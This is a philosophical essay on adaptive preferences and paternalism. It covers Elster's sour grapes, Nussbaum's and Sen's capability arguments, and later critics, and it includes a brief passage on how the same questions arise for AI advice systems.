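# Adaptive preferences and when outsiders claim to know a person's interests better

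## What it means to say that a preference is adaptive

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because better options were, or seemed, closed to them. The idea matters because welfare economics, development policy and everyday courtesy all rely on asking people what they want and believing the answer. If people limit their wants to fit their circumstances, their answers may reflect those circumstances more than what would be good for them. Critics worry that the idea gives outsiders an excuse to stop listening to what people say they want.

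In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children on hers, and she also did all the housework. She did not complain. She saw this as how things were and would be, and spent no time wishing for another arrangement. If an interviewer had asked whether she was content, she might have said yes. Nussbaum argues that this kind of acceptance does not show that the arrangement was acceptable.

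### Preference, choice, contentment and wellbeing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's own comparative evaluation, always of the form "A prefers X to Y". So the question "does Jayamma prefer her wage?" is incomplete until we specify the alternative. She presumably prefers it to no wage, but it would be surprising if she preferred it to the men's wage, and nothing in her silence suggests that she did.

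Choice is what a person does with the options in front of her. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states. Nussbaum objects that this leaves no way to talk about wishes that people never act on, and that we have to interpret an act before we can infer a preference from it. Another woman in the book, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot, and she was terrified about how she would survive if she left. An observer who went only by her behaviour would correctly record a preference for staying, given what leaving would have meant, but would miss that she disliked the abuse all along. Vasanti eventually left, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

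Stated contentment is also distinct, because it is a person's report of how she feels about her life. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about their condition and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards their discontent rose sharply, and they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food. They were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back. Yet the programme might well have been judged a failure on the basis of a survey that measured only satisfaction with local conditions.

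Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral value and from happiness in the everyday sense of a contented mood. What a person prefers or chooses can differ from what is good for them, even when they haven't adapted to anything. For example, a mother may choose to give her share of a meal to her children and prefer that they have it, but she still goes hungry.

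How much an adapted preference counts depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers mostly use Derek Parfit's 1984 division of theories of wellbeing into three kinds, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes and disputes.

- On **hedonistic theories**, the best life for someone is the happiest one. If Jayamma really is content, her contentment counts in full, however she came by it, although a hedonist can still ask whether she would have enjoyed a fairer life more.
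- On **desire-fulfilment theories**, the best life is the one that best fulfils her desires. Few defenders count every desire. The economist John Harsanyi, whose view Nussbaum examines at length, counts only "true" preferences, the ones a person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Whether Jayamma's acceptance passes depends almost entirely on that last condition, which Harsanyi leaves vague.
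- On **objective list theories**, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. An adapted preference is then at most a clue to what is good for her, and possibly a misleading one.

Nussbaum criticizes Harsanyi's condition as vague. It would be natural to say that a person chooses badly when she is afraid or has learned to think of herself as worth little. But a definition of "true" preferences that requires freedom from fear and a sense of one's own dignity depends on a view about what is good for people, and so goes well beyond counting what they want.

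### Discounting, overriding and paternalism

To discount a preference is to give it less weight than usual in judging what is good for a person or how to treat them. To override it is to act against it. A labour inspector who hears no complaints about pay at the kiln but still reports that it is unequal has discounted the women's acceptance of it. If the inspector bars women from the kiln for their own good while they protest that they need the work, the inspector has overridden their preference. The Andhra Pradesh programme, as Nussbaum describes it, only discounted the women's preferences. The government did not treat their lack of complaint as conclusive, and it set out to change their minds.

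Overriding people's preferences for their own good is the central case of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for it: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only in the belief that it will benefit that person. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge whom nobody can warn because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would interfere only with uninformed or involuntary choices, and so would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

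Adaptive preferences fit this division badly. The man at the bridge lacks one fact, which someone who spoke his language could easily tell him. Jayamma already knew what the kiln paid her. If her acceptance was defective, the defect lay in what she had come to regard as possible or as owed to her. People disagree about whether such a defect makes a choice uninformed or involuntary. Those who think it does can present intervention as soft paternalism, which even many anti-paternalists accept, while those who think it does not will regard the same intervention as hard.

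Ben-Moshe draws a related distinction in *Internal and External Paternalism*. In some cases a person's judgment is mistaken by a standard internal to her own point of view, including that of her "true" or "ideal" self, while in others the standard is wholly external. In hindsight, Vasanti's later convictions about her bodily integrity make it easy to argue that her earlier judgment was mistaken by an internal standard. While she was still in the marriage, an outsider could only have guessed at those convictions.

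### The four-step argument

People who move from "she has adapted" to "we should do something about it" usually rely on an argument with four steps, though they seldom write all of them down:

1. Constraint shaped the preference.
2. So the preference is poor evidence of the person's good.
3. An outsider has better evidence.
4. So the outsider may act on it.

Each step needs support of its own, and each can fail while the ones before it stand.

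**Step 1** is a claim about causes. This claim is central to Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, the 1983 book that gave adaptive preferences their name. The fox in the fable thinks the grapes are sour because he is convinced he cannot have them. The content of a preference therefore does not show whether it is adaptive. Two women may both want a quiet life at home, but if one turned down a career and the other never had the chance of one, only the second woman's preference could be adaptive. The step also excludes ignorance, coercion, addiction and ordinary learning. A person who is merely ignorant of a fact changes her mind on learning it, whereas an adapted preference can persist. Coercion changes what a person does by threatening her, and can leave what she wants unchanged. Addiction drives a person towards something she may sincerely wish she did not want, while someone who has adapted may feel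 no such conflict. In ordinary learning, a person dislikes an option because she has tried it, not because she lacks it. Real cases mix these conditions. The women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, had low expectations and also seem to have lacked some basic information about hygiene and nutrition.

Observers get step 1 wrong in predictable ways. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, relays a list of hazards from the philosopher Serene Khader, two of which apply here. One is mistaking a structural constraint for a psychological one. A worker who keeps quiet because she would lose her job if she complained has made a calculation rather than adapted her preferences. The other is misreading a trade-off, as when a woman accepts one loss to protect something she cares about more and the observer concludes that she does not mind the loss.

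**Step 2** moves from a preference's origin to its worth as evidence. The obvious problem is that circumstances shape everyone's preferences, including the good ones. A runner whose knee gives out may take up choral singing and come to love it. She would never have joined the choir with two good knees, but it would be odd to call her enthusiasm suspect. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and proposes to sort good preferences from bad by the person's own appraisal of them.

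Nussbaum gives an example in which shaping preferences seems good. Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad, made films in which poor women did unfamiliar things such as health work, and the women who watched them gained the confidence to try. Nussbaum points out that violent pornographic videos also shape preferences, and can teach women that they exist to be abused. She doubts that any purely formal test separates the two kinds of influence, and thinks people approve of Datania's films because they already consider self-respect and economic agency good. If she is right, step 2 never follows from step 1 alone. It also needs a premise about which influences are bad, and much of the literature is a search for that premise.

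**Step 3** compares two sources of evidence, so showing that one is poor does not show that the other is better. Outsiders can most easily have the better evidence on questions of health. The economist Christopher Bliss, who otherwise firmly defends measuring people's standard of living by their own preferences, grants that the inhabitants of a poor country may not realise how unhealthy they are and that an expert will. An expert on anaemia has no similar standing on whether a marriage is worth keeping or a religious life worth leading. Outsiders may also fail to recognise a good life when it takes a form that their own class or culture lacks, which is the remaining hazard on Khader's list.

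**Step 4** moves from knowing what is better for someone to being permitted to act on it. A doctor may know that a patient would be better off without cigarettes and still have no right to confiscate them. On Kantian views, taking a decision away from a competent adult for her own good fails to respect her as a rational agent, however bad the decision. Autonomy, roughly the capacity to govern one's own life, is supposed to rule out such interference, so theories of autonomy under oppression bear directly on this step. Much also depends on what "act" means, since it covers forcing someone out of a marriage, showing her a film, and writing a guarantee of equal pay into a constitution. Nussbaum considers only the last kind of case, the choice of basic political principles, so a reader can accept her argument without taking a position on forcing someone out of a marriage.

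People who appear to disagree about "adaptive preferences" are often disagreeing about different steps. Bruckner attacks step 2, Khader's warnings concern steps 1 and 3, and anti-paternalists can accept all three and still reject step 4. Nussbaum describes two extreme positions. One, which she calls subjective welfarism, treats all existing preferences as equal for political purposes, and so rejects step 2 entirely. The other, which she calls platonism, holds that what people want is basically irrelevant to what is good, so the history of a preference hardly matters. She thinks both are untenable, and objects that welfarists must say an unjust wage structure should stay because Jayamma accepted it. That objection seems too quick, because putting up with a wage one cannot change is different from preferring it to a higher one, and a theory based on preferences can take into account that Jayamma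 would have taken the higher wage. Nussbaum's objection is stronger when the adaptation goes deeper, as when a woman offered equal pay would sincerely turn it down as improper.

The same four steps arise for anyone who gives advice, including AI systems, which now give a great deal of it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help her decline a promotion because jobs like that are not for people like her. She has stated a preference and hinted at where it came from. The system could draft the letter, ask what she means, or argue for the promotion, and its developers influence which it does before she types anything. A friend would know something about her employer, her family and how she talked about the job last year. The system may have little beyond her message, which makes step 3 hard to establish. Any tendency the developers build in, whether to go along with such requests or to second-guess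 them, will also affect every user who writes something similar, including those who have thought it over carefully and just don't want the job.

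## How an unavailable option stops being wanted

In the fable, the fox at first wants the grapes, then says they are sour and walks off. Elster (1982) proposes an explanation for this change in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, an essay he also used as a chapter of his 1983 book.

An option closes, or a person becomes convinced that it has, but she still wants it. Elster thinks that wanting a great many things one cannot have is hard to live with. She could deal with the frustration deliberately, by working out its source and training herself to want something else. In a case of sour grapes, a process that she neither starts nor notices instead lowers her opinion of the option until its absence stops bothering her. Elster says this happens "behind my back" and attributes it to a drive rather than a conscious desire. His example is the reduction of cognitive dissonance,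 the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for easing the discomfort of clashing attitudes. Psychologists have since studied it in experiments on rationalization.

### The fox's missing loss

To see why this matters to Elster, suppose a fox rates each of three fruits out of 10, and a farmer then fences off the vine.

| | Grapes | Raspberries | Strawberries | Best he can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fence | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
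| Just after the fence | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| After adapting | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

At first the fence makes the fox 4 points worse off, because he eats raspberries, which he rates at 6, instead of grapes, which he rates at 10. Then he adapts and rates grapes at only 2. If the farmer now asks how much worse off the fence makes the fox, the answer is not at all, because the fox would eat raspberries even without it.

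A utilitarian who judges by the fox's current preferences will not detect the lost 4 points. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a satisfied preference as one whose content comes true, whether or not the person feels fulfilled. The adapted fox prefers raspberries to the other fruits, and he gets raspberries. Elster objects that the fence produced the low rating, so the low rating can't justify the fence. Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* separates two objections. The first is that if people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, and the theory would be no help in choosing between policies. The second is that it seems plain the fox would have done better with the grapes.

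The utilitarian can reply by comparing the fox's scores over time. The fox used to score 10 and now scores 6, so there is a loss. This comparison requires a cardinal measure, which records how much a person wants things, rather than an ordinal one, which records only the order of their preferences. Elster accepts that cardinal utilitarianism can give an answer in such cases, but he thinks the answer is sometimes a bad one. His main example is the Industrial Revolution. He specifies only which totals are larger, so these numbers are also invented.

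| | Pre-industrial life | Industrial life | Fairer industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated by pre-industrial wants | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Rated by industrial wants | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The villagers start at a welfare level of 8, with nothing they would like better. Industry arrives, their wants grow, and they end up at 6, wishing for a fairer society but unwilling to return to a life they now rate at 3. An ordinal utilitarian can't recommend either life, because the villagers preferred the old one before the change and prefer the new one after it. A cardinal utilitarian compares 8 with 6 and concludes that they should have stayed as they were. Elster, who compares adaptation to a tranquilliser that people give themselves, rejects this conclusion. He counts the villagers' new ambitions as a gain in autonomy, and he does not believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain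 in autonomy.

Elster concedes that the villagers may be unhappy because they expect too much too soon, in which case a utilitarian could dismiss their frustration as the result of a mistake. A classic study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to inflated hopes. Elster suggests that soldiers may instead have stopped suppressing their ambitions once promotion became a real possibility. He sees no simple way to tell the two kinds of frustration apart.

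Mongin (1991) raises a different difficulty. To fill in the top row of the table, a villager would have to rate an industrial society he has never seen, which would take a premonition of the future. Comparing 8 with 6 takes much less information. Anyone who claims that a contented person would have wanted more in other circumstances faces the same difficulty, because the claim depends on a rating that nobody took.

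### Other ways that wants change

Elster imagines failing to get a promotion he had badly wanted. If he tells himself his superiors fear his ability, he is misreading the situation, which is rationalization. If he decides the top job was not worth having, that is sour grapes. He might also rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure the lesser job allows, which would be character planning.

The fable fits this scheme badly because the fox mistakenly believes that ripe grapes are sour. Holton therefore calls it a slightly inaccurate illustration. A better example would be a fox who knows the grapes are ripe but no longer wants them. Several defences of adaptation work for that fox but not for the one who is mistaken about the grapes.

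In character planning, which Stoics and Buddhists recommend, a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets about changing her wants. Elster thinks its results also tend to differ from those of adaptation, which overshoots. The fox would have stopped being frustrated once he valued grapes at 6, the same as raspberries, but he lowered them to 2. Adaptation also tends to lower the value a person places on what she can't have, whereas a planner tries to raise the value she places on what she has. Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory cannot easily express this last contrast, because its scales have no absolute zero. A fox who cuts grapes from 10 to 2 and leaves the berries at 6 and 4 has, on such a scale, the same preferences as one who keeps grapes at 10 and raises the berries to 14 and 12. Elster says that in general we can tell adaptation from planning only by looking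 at how the want formed.

Elster also came to doubt how far people can choose their own characters. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, he admits to having been too enthusiastic about the idea, and sees hubris in thinking one can master one's own soul. Holton likens such attempts to those of insomniacs, who mostly make things worse by trying to fall asleep.

Learning is harder to separate from adaptation. Suppose a farm labourer is reluctant to leave for better wages in the city, then moves and comes to prefer city life. Elster asks what would happen if he went back. If he came to prefer the country again, his surroundings were producing the preference. If he still preferred the city, he had probably learned something about it. The test is only a rough guide, since addictions can be irreversible too. In employment policy, a learned preference deserves extra weight because the labourer now knows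 both city and country life. But if his preferences just change with where he lives, they would justify moving him in either direction, so planners can't use them to decide whether he should move.

The fox stops wanting the grapes because he cannot reach them, but in precommitment a person restricts their own options because of what they already want, as Ulysses does when he has himself tied to the mast. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They may later want to stay only because leaving is hard, and Elster mentions people who refuse to marry for that reason.

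Counteradaptive preferences, the opposite of sour grapes, are preferences for whatever one does not have. Elster's example is a man who prefers London when he lives in Paris and Paris when he lives in London. Mongin objects that this man can move whenever he likes, so he is reacting to where he is and not to what he is unable to have. The saying that the grass is always greener on the other side of the fence is a better match. Elster also borrows a case from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in which someone obsessed with novelty accepts a series of ruinous trades. He starts with 1/2 unit of one good and 3/2 units of another, which he trades for 3/4 and 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then 3/8 and 1/4. Each trade gives him more of the good he had less of, but his total falls from 2 units to 5/8. Elster finds adaptive preferences the harder problem for ethics because losing them can make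 a person freer but more miserable, while losing counteradaptive ones makes her both freer and better off.

Manipulation could also change what people want. The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that the supreme exercise of power may be to give people the desires one wants them to have. Elster agrees that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he doubts that rulers could bring this about on purpose. He thinks the subjects become content because contentment brings them relief. He adds that inventing an ideology to justify their oppression does not mean they created the oppression.

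### Elster's tests for an autonomous want

Elster admits that he cannot define an autonomous want, but he offers some signs of one. If a woman wants to stay at home, is free to do so, and knows that she is also free not to, necessity cannot have shaped her want. If she wants many things she cannot have, she evidently does not tend to adjust her wants to her options.

He also tentatively proposes that a change in someone's options should never completely reverse one of her rankings. If she strictly prefers x to y, a new set of options may make her indifferent between them, but it should not make her strictly prefer y to x. His example of such a reversal is a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, would rather be a guard than either a prisoner or a free civilian. The fox also fails this test, since he used to rate grapes at 10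 and raspberries at 6, and now rates grapes at 2 and raspberries still at 6. If his rating of grapes had fallen only to 6, he would have passed.

The villagers also fail this test. They preferred the old life to the industrial one by 8 to 5, and now prefer the industrial life by 6 to 3. Mongin notices that Elster still treats them as having gained autonomy, because they now want a fairer society that they cannot get. The labourer who learned that he liked the city would fail the test too. A complete reversal of preferences is a reason to ask what happened, but it does not show that the person adapted.

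### Drawing the line between adaptation and planning

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that adaptation damages autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains after removing the desires that bad mechanisms produced. That is circular, because the reader needs to know what autonomy is to tell which mechanisms are bad. Colburn also finds three ways the book separates adaptation from character planning, and rejects each.

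Elster sometimes contrasts a "purely causal" process with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires. But character planning has causes too. He also contrasts unconscious processes with conscious ones. Hunger and tiredness create desires without any conscious decision, though, and it would be too strict to treat wanting dinner or sleep as a threat to a person's autonomy.

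The remaining contrast is between drives and meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. It fits Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin's view that autonomy depends on a person's higher-order endorsement of her desires. Colburn takes a counterexample from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to have no disobedient wants, and this unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. Because a meta-preference has shaped her want, this criterion classes the case as character planning, although it looks much more like adaptation. Colburn's converse case is someone who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food. He thinks an ordinary desire shapes her taste, yet she is clearly planning. This case is weaker than Friedman's, because anyone who sets out to acquire a taste presumably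 wants to have it, which is already a meta-preference.

### Covert influence

Colburn's own account starts from a definition of autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions:

- **Endorsement:** if the person reflected on what to pursue in life, she would judge some things to be valuable. She need not actually reflect. A gifted pianist who becomes a geneticist may never have weighed music against medicine, but she could explain her choice if someone asked.
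- **Independence:** nothing interferes with her reflection in a way that stops the decision from being hers.

Colburn argues that covert influence destroys independence, though he does not offer a complete theory of independence. An influence is covert when it explains a person's preference only as long as she does not know about it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people in the audience find that they want some. A woman in the audience would probably say on reflection that ice cream is worth having, so she meets the endorsement condition. But she fails the independence condition, because the frames explain her desire and she could not give them as her reason. If someone tells her about the frames, she may find her own reasons for wanting ice cream, which then explain her desire, or she may disown the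 desire and be left with a craving.

Colburn says that the fox thinks he has gone off the grapes because they are sour, and could not go on believing this if he knew that his only reason was that he couldn't reach them. A Stoic who says that he taught himself not to want the grapes because he couldn't have them is giving the true explanation and knows it. A desire for dinner can also persist when a person knows that an empty stomach is causing it.

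This is a clear improvement on all three of Elster's contrasts, but it fits the mistaken fox better than the fox who has only lost his taste. The second fox could say "I went off grapes when the fence went up" and still not want them. It fits Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, even less well. She would learn nothing from being told that she accepted her lower pay because she saw no prospect of anything else, so her acceptance does not look covert. Either it was more autonomous than critics suppose, or covertness is not the main problem in cases like hers.

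Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. The ice cream case gives this some support. If the woman hears about the frames, thinks it over and still wants ice cream, it is hard to see what harm the hidden origin does now. Colburn's theory then matters mainly as a reason to tell people what shaped their wants and see whether those wants last. An outsider can do that only after correctly identifying the cause.

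Other philosophers look for the fault in the person's reasoning. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains the view, the fox changes his opinion of these particular grapes without changing his reasons for liking one kind of thing more than another. Colburn rejects the view, following David Zimmerman, who argues that Bovens misses some kinds of adaptation by looking at the content of preferences. A fox who came to dislike all sweet fruit would have consistent tastes again, even if the change had happened entirely without his awareness.

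*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) builds on Bovens, partly in answer to Dale Dorsey's claim that adaptation itself is a red herring. In one of its examples, a driver with a long commute cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior, but the efficient car becomes unavailable. The driver now has good reason to stop trying to buy that car, but no reason to care less about fuel efficiency, since the commute is as long as ever. This seems the best diagnosis of the mistaken fox, who thinks less of the fruit because a fence keeps him from it.

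### Defences of adapting

Donald Bruckner, in an earlier defence of adaptive preferences, considers whether a person could keep a preference autonomously, not whether she acquired it that way. On his test, an adaptive preference is rational if she would endorse it on examining it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, illustrates the point with Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would do her real harm. The Stoic passes Bruckner's test easily. So may the fox who has lost his taste for grapes, if he thinks it over and finds that he is happy with raspberries. The mistaken fox should fail, because on examination he would find no evidence that the grapes were sour. But his result depends largely on how hard he has to look,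 since a brief glance might leave his mistake in place and almost no one could meet a demand for full information. Friedman's obedient wife might also pass, if the upbringing that made her obedient also led her to endorse her obedience.

Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, argues against the idea that autonomy and rationality are incompatible with adjusting one's desires to what one can achieve. He traces the idea to a defective conception of human experience and rationality, which he thinks rational choice theory shares. Elster would agree about the Stoic, since he accepts that people can find freedom in embracing the inevitable, so the dispute must be about the many people who adjust without planning to. If Sandven is right, the fox who quietly loses interest in the grapes may have done nothing irrational, though a fox who wrongly concludes that they are sour still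 holds a false belief.

Breakey has the most to say about these middle cases. He describes a process that he names Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which a person stops wanting something because wanting it was not making her happy. It can be largely unconscious, as long as she is aware at some level that her pursuit is failing and has no reason to expect better. He gives several reasons for thinking this wise:

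- Wanting what one cannot get brings disappointment and anxiety, and it takes time and effort away from other aims.
- Adapting can bring people closer to what is really good for human beings. Children who wish they could fly lose nothing by getting over it.
- In the Stoic philosopher Epictetus's view, anyone who can grant or refuse what a person wants is her master, so giving up the want can make her freer.

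Breakey thinks Elster drew too sharp a line between planned and unplanned change. Someone who burns an ex-lover's photographs, or tells himself to grow up, is shaping his own wants, though with far less planning than a Stoic training regime involves. This seems right, and it is at least partly compatible with Colburn's view, since a person who has got over an old love can usually accept that she stopped hoping because it was hopeless.

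Breakey does not defend the mistaken fox, who he says changes his picture of reality to suit his preferences. He also does not defend someone who works up a dislike for whatever she cannot have and dwells on its defects. Breakey thinks this habit explains many of Elster's examples, including the overshooting. It also explains why the change reverses so quickly. If the grapes came within reach, she would admit she had wanted them all along. Breakey denies that Vasanti had adapted to her abusive marriage in his sense. She had learned to think she could do nothing about it and that her own happiness did not count, which he calls resignation.

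On Breakey's view, even a well-founded adaptation has limited authority. Suppose a woman has no chance of paid work and has sensibly stopped wanting it. Her preference is a good reason not to push her into a job, but it does not support keeping jobs closed to other women, who may not share the situation that made it sensible. If she concludes that paid work is wrong for all women, including her daughters, she has started to reason like the fox, who decided the grapes were sour because he could not reach them.

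## Why Sen and Nussbaum distrust the contentment of deprived people

Unlike Elster's fox, who wanted the grapes until he found he couldn't reach them, many deprived people never wanted what they lack, because they grew up without schooling, clean water or an income of their own. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are mostly concerned with people like these. Both conclude that governments should judge how well people are doing by their capabilities rather than by how satisfied they are. Capabilities are real opportunities to do or be something, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. Sen introduced the concept in his 1979 Tanner Lectures, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*.

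### Two equally satisfied women

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as riding a bicycle or being healthy. A person has the capability for it if she has the power to achieve it and nothing in her circumstances prevents her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* gives Sen's example of two hungry people, one who cannot get food and one who is fasting for religious reasons or in protest. Both have the same functioning, being hungry, but only the person who is fasting has the capability to eat.

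Suppose an interviewer visits two neighbours, Rekha and Sunita, on the same day.

| | Rekha | Sunita |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life, out of 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Has she eaten today? | No | No |
| Could she have eaten? | Yes, she is fasting | No, there is no food in the house |
| Does she earn a wage? | No | No |
| Could she earn one? | Yes, she turned down a clerk's job | No, nobody nearby will hire a woman who can't read |

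The two women are equally well off if judged by satisfaction. Their functionings match too, since both are hungry and neither earns anything. They differ only in what they could do, and on Sen's view this makes Sunita much worse off, despite her satisfaction score of 7. A government that went by satisfaction would have no reason to help Sunita before Rekha.

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to Sen that it is unclear what counts as something a person "could" do. A resident of Los Angeles could breathe clean air by moving away, but she may be unable to afford the move. Vasanti could in one sense have left her abusive husband at any time, but if leaving meant destitution, that was not much of an opportunity. Anyone who records capabilities has to decide how much hardship an option can involve before it no longer counts as a real one.

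### Sen's argument

Sen observes that people's sense of what is feasible affects what they "dare to desire" and what they are pained not to get. Someone who has gone without for years learns to want less and to enjoy small mercies. She may then be hungry, homeless and ill and still score well on measures of happiness and desire fulfilment. These measures are likely to be least accurate for the people who have been deprived longest, because they have had the most time to adapt. A banker who lost everything last month will probably complain more than a labourer who has always been poor, so officials who give priority to the most dissatisfied people will help the banker first.

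Nussbaum retells Sen's example in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*. A year after the Bengal famine of 1943, a public health institute surveyed people living near Calcutta. Among widowers, 45.6% ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, and none chose "indifferent", although widows in India tended to be especially badly off for food and health. Sen later drew a similar contrast between the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar.

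The gap is enormous, but the percentages don't show which group misjudged its health. Nussbaum points out that the widowers may have complained more because they had lost the person who used to look after them. The figures also don't distinguish a widow who felt well from one who thought it was not her place to complain. And because the question was about health rather than wants, Sen must assume, plausibly, that a woman who doesn't think of herself as ill will not want treatment in order to draw a conclusion about preferences.

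Sen also has an argument that does not depend on adaptation. He says that a person's inability to get the nourishment she needs matters in itself, and not only because it makes her dissatisfied. Even if every undernourished person complained loudly, Sen would still count the missing food rather than the complaints. His case for measuring capabilities would therefore hold even if adaptation turned out to be rare, though his claim that satisfaction understates long-standing deprivation would not.

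All this supports a change in how governments and researchers compare people's lives. A statistician may record Sunita as deprived despite her 7, and the government may build a school in response, but it does not follow that an official may force her to attend. In the four-step argument, Sen gives a reason to doubt that contentment is good evidence and suggests better evidence for public evaluation. He says nothing here that permits anyone to override Sunita's decisions about her own life.

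### Vasanti and Jayamma

Nussbaum's aim is more ambitious than Sen's. She wants to find principles that a constitution could guarantee, including a minimum level of certain capabilities that every government owes to every citizen. She has drawn up a list of those capabilities, which Sen has never done. She explains why people's existing preferences cannot provide these principles in a chapter of *Women and Human Development*, and she also published an article with the same title as the chapter (2001). She tests her argument on the lives of two women she met in India, whom she describes in more detail in the book's introduction, "Feminism and International Development."

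Vasanti's husband gambled and drank away the household money. When it ran out, he had a vasectomy to collect a cash payment from the local government, which left her with no children to help support her. After he became violent, she eventually went back to her own family. She slept on the floor of her late father's shop and earned a little by making eyeholes for sari tops on his old machine. Her brothers lent her money for another machine, but she disliked depending on them, so she repaid them with a loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a union that also runs a bank for women. By the time Nussbaum met her, she was making a decent living and had repaid most of the bank loan.

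Jayamma carried bricks for about forty-five years, 500 to 700 a day, twenty at a time on a plank on her head. She never earned more than five rupees a day. Men usually carried bricks for a while, then moved on to moulding them or loading the kiln, which was lighter work and paid up to twice as much. Women were never allowed to learn those jobs. In her sixties, when she could no longer carry bricks, the village office refused her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons, though they refused to support her. She would not become a domestic servant. Her community thought the work degrading, and she said a servant is allied with a class that is her enemy.

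A woman who gives that reason has not accepted everything about her position. Nussbaum also gives two accounts of Jayamma that are hard to reconcile. In the chapter, she says Jayamma did not think the division of labour at the kiln was bad. In the introduction, she says Jayamma felt she had a bad deal but saw no way of changing it. If the introduction is right, Jayamma still wanted better pay but had stopped expecting it. She also had reasons to keep the job, since it was steadier than building or farm work and she could bring her children along. That would make her closer to the women the philosopher Uma Narayan describes, who bargain with constraints they see clearly.

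Nussbaum's account of how people recover from adaptation may explain part of the discrepancy. She thinks a woman has to realise that her situation is bad, and then see herself as a citizen with a right to something better. Vasanti always knew that the beatings were bad but did not at first think they violated her rights, so Nussbaum calls her adaptation the shallowest. The malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh neither realised that their situation was bad nor thought they had a right to something better. Jayamma may have disliked her deal without thinking it unjust. That would make her more like Vasanti than the chapter suggests, and a weaker example of someone whose wants had shrunk.

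### From a lost desire to a lifelong habit

As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people with such ambitions drop them when they discover what they can achieve. They fit Elster's pattern because they adjust their wants to their limits without planning to, but few people would call this a misfortune. Elster is more worried about people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that he can't explain why their case is worse than the singer's without an account of what people have a right to, which he does not provide.

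Nussbaum also thinks Elster's pattern leaves people out. A girl who learns from the start that school is not for girls may never have wanted to go, so she has no desire to give up. Sen's examples include people like her, but are narrower than Elster's in that they all concern basic goods such as health and food, rather than ambitions such as singing at La Scala. Nussbaum uses John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* to explain how such preferences form. Mill compared husbands to feudal lords, but said that lords were satisfied with obedience, which they could get by force. He argued that men wanted their wives to be willing, and so used the whole of women's education to teach submission.

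This makes the theory apply to many more people, but it also removes the evidence that made the fox easy to judge. An observer could compare his original rating of grapes, 10, with his later rating of 2. A fox born behind the fence has no earlier rating. Nussbaum therefore needs another standard for saying that he has missed anything, and she uses her list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

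Nussbaum says that when a society chooses its basic principles, a habitual preference for going without something on her list should not count, while an equally habitual preference for having it should. Since both preferences come from habit, she must be excluding the first because of its content. This may be why readers have struggled to find a theory of adaptation in her work. Terlazzo (2014), in *The perfectionism of Nussbaum's adaptive preferences*, observes that the idea of adaptive preferences motivates much of Nussbaum's work but that she never gives a clear account of it. Terlazzo then asks how far the idea commits Nussbaum to perfectionism, the view that the state should promote some ways of living because they are better.

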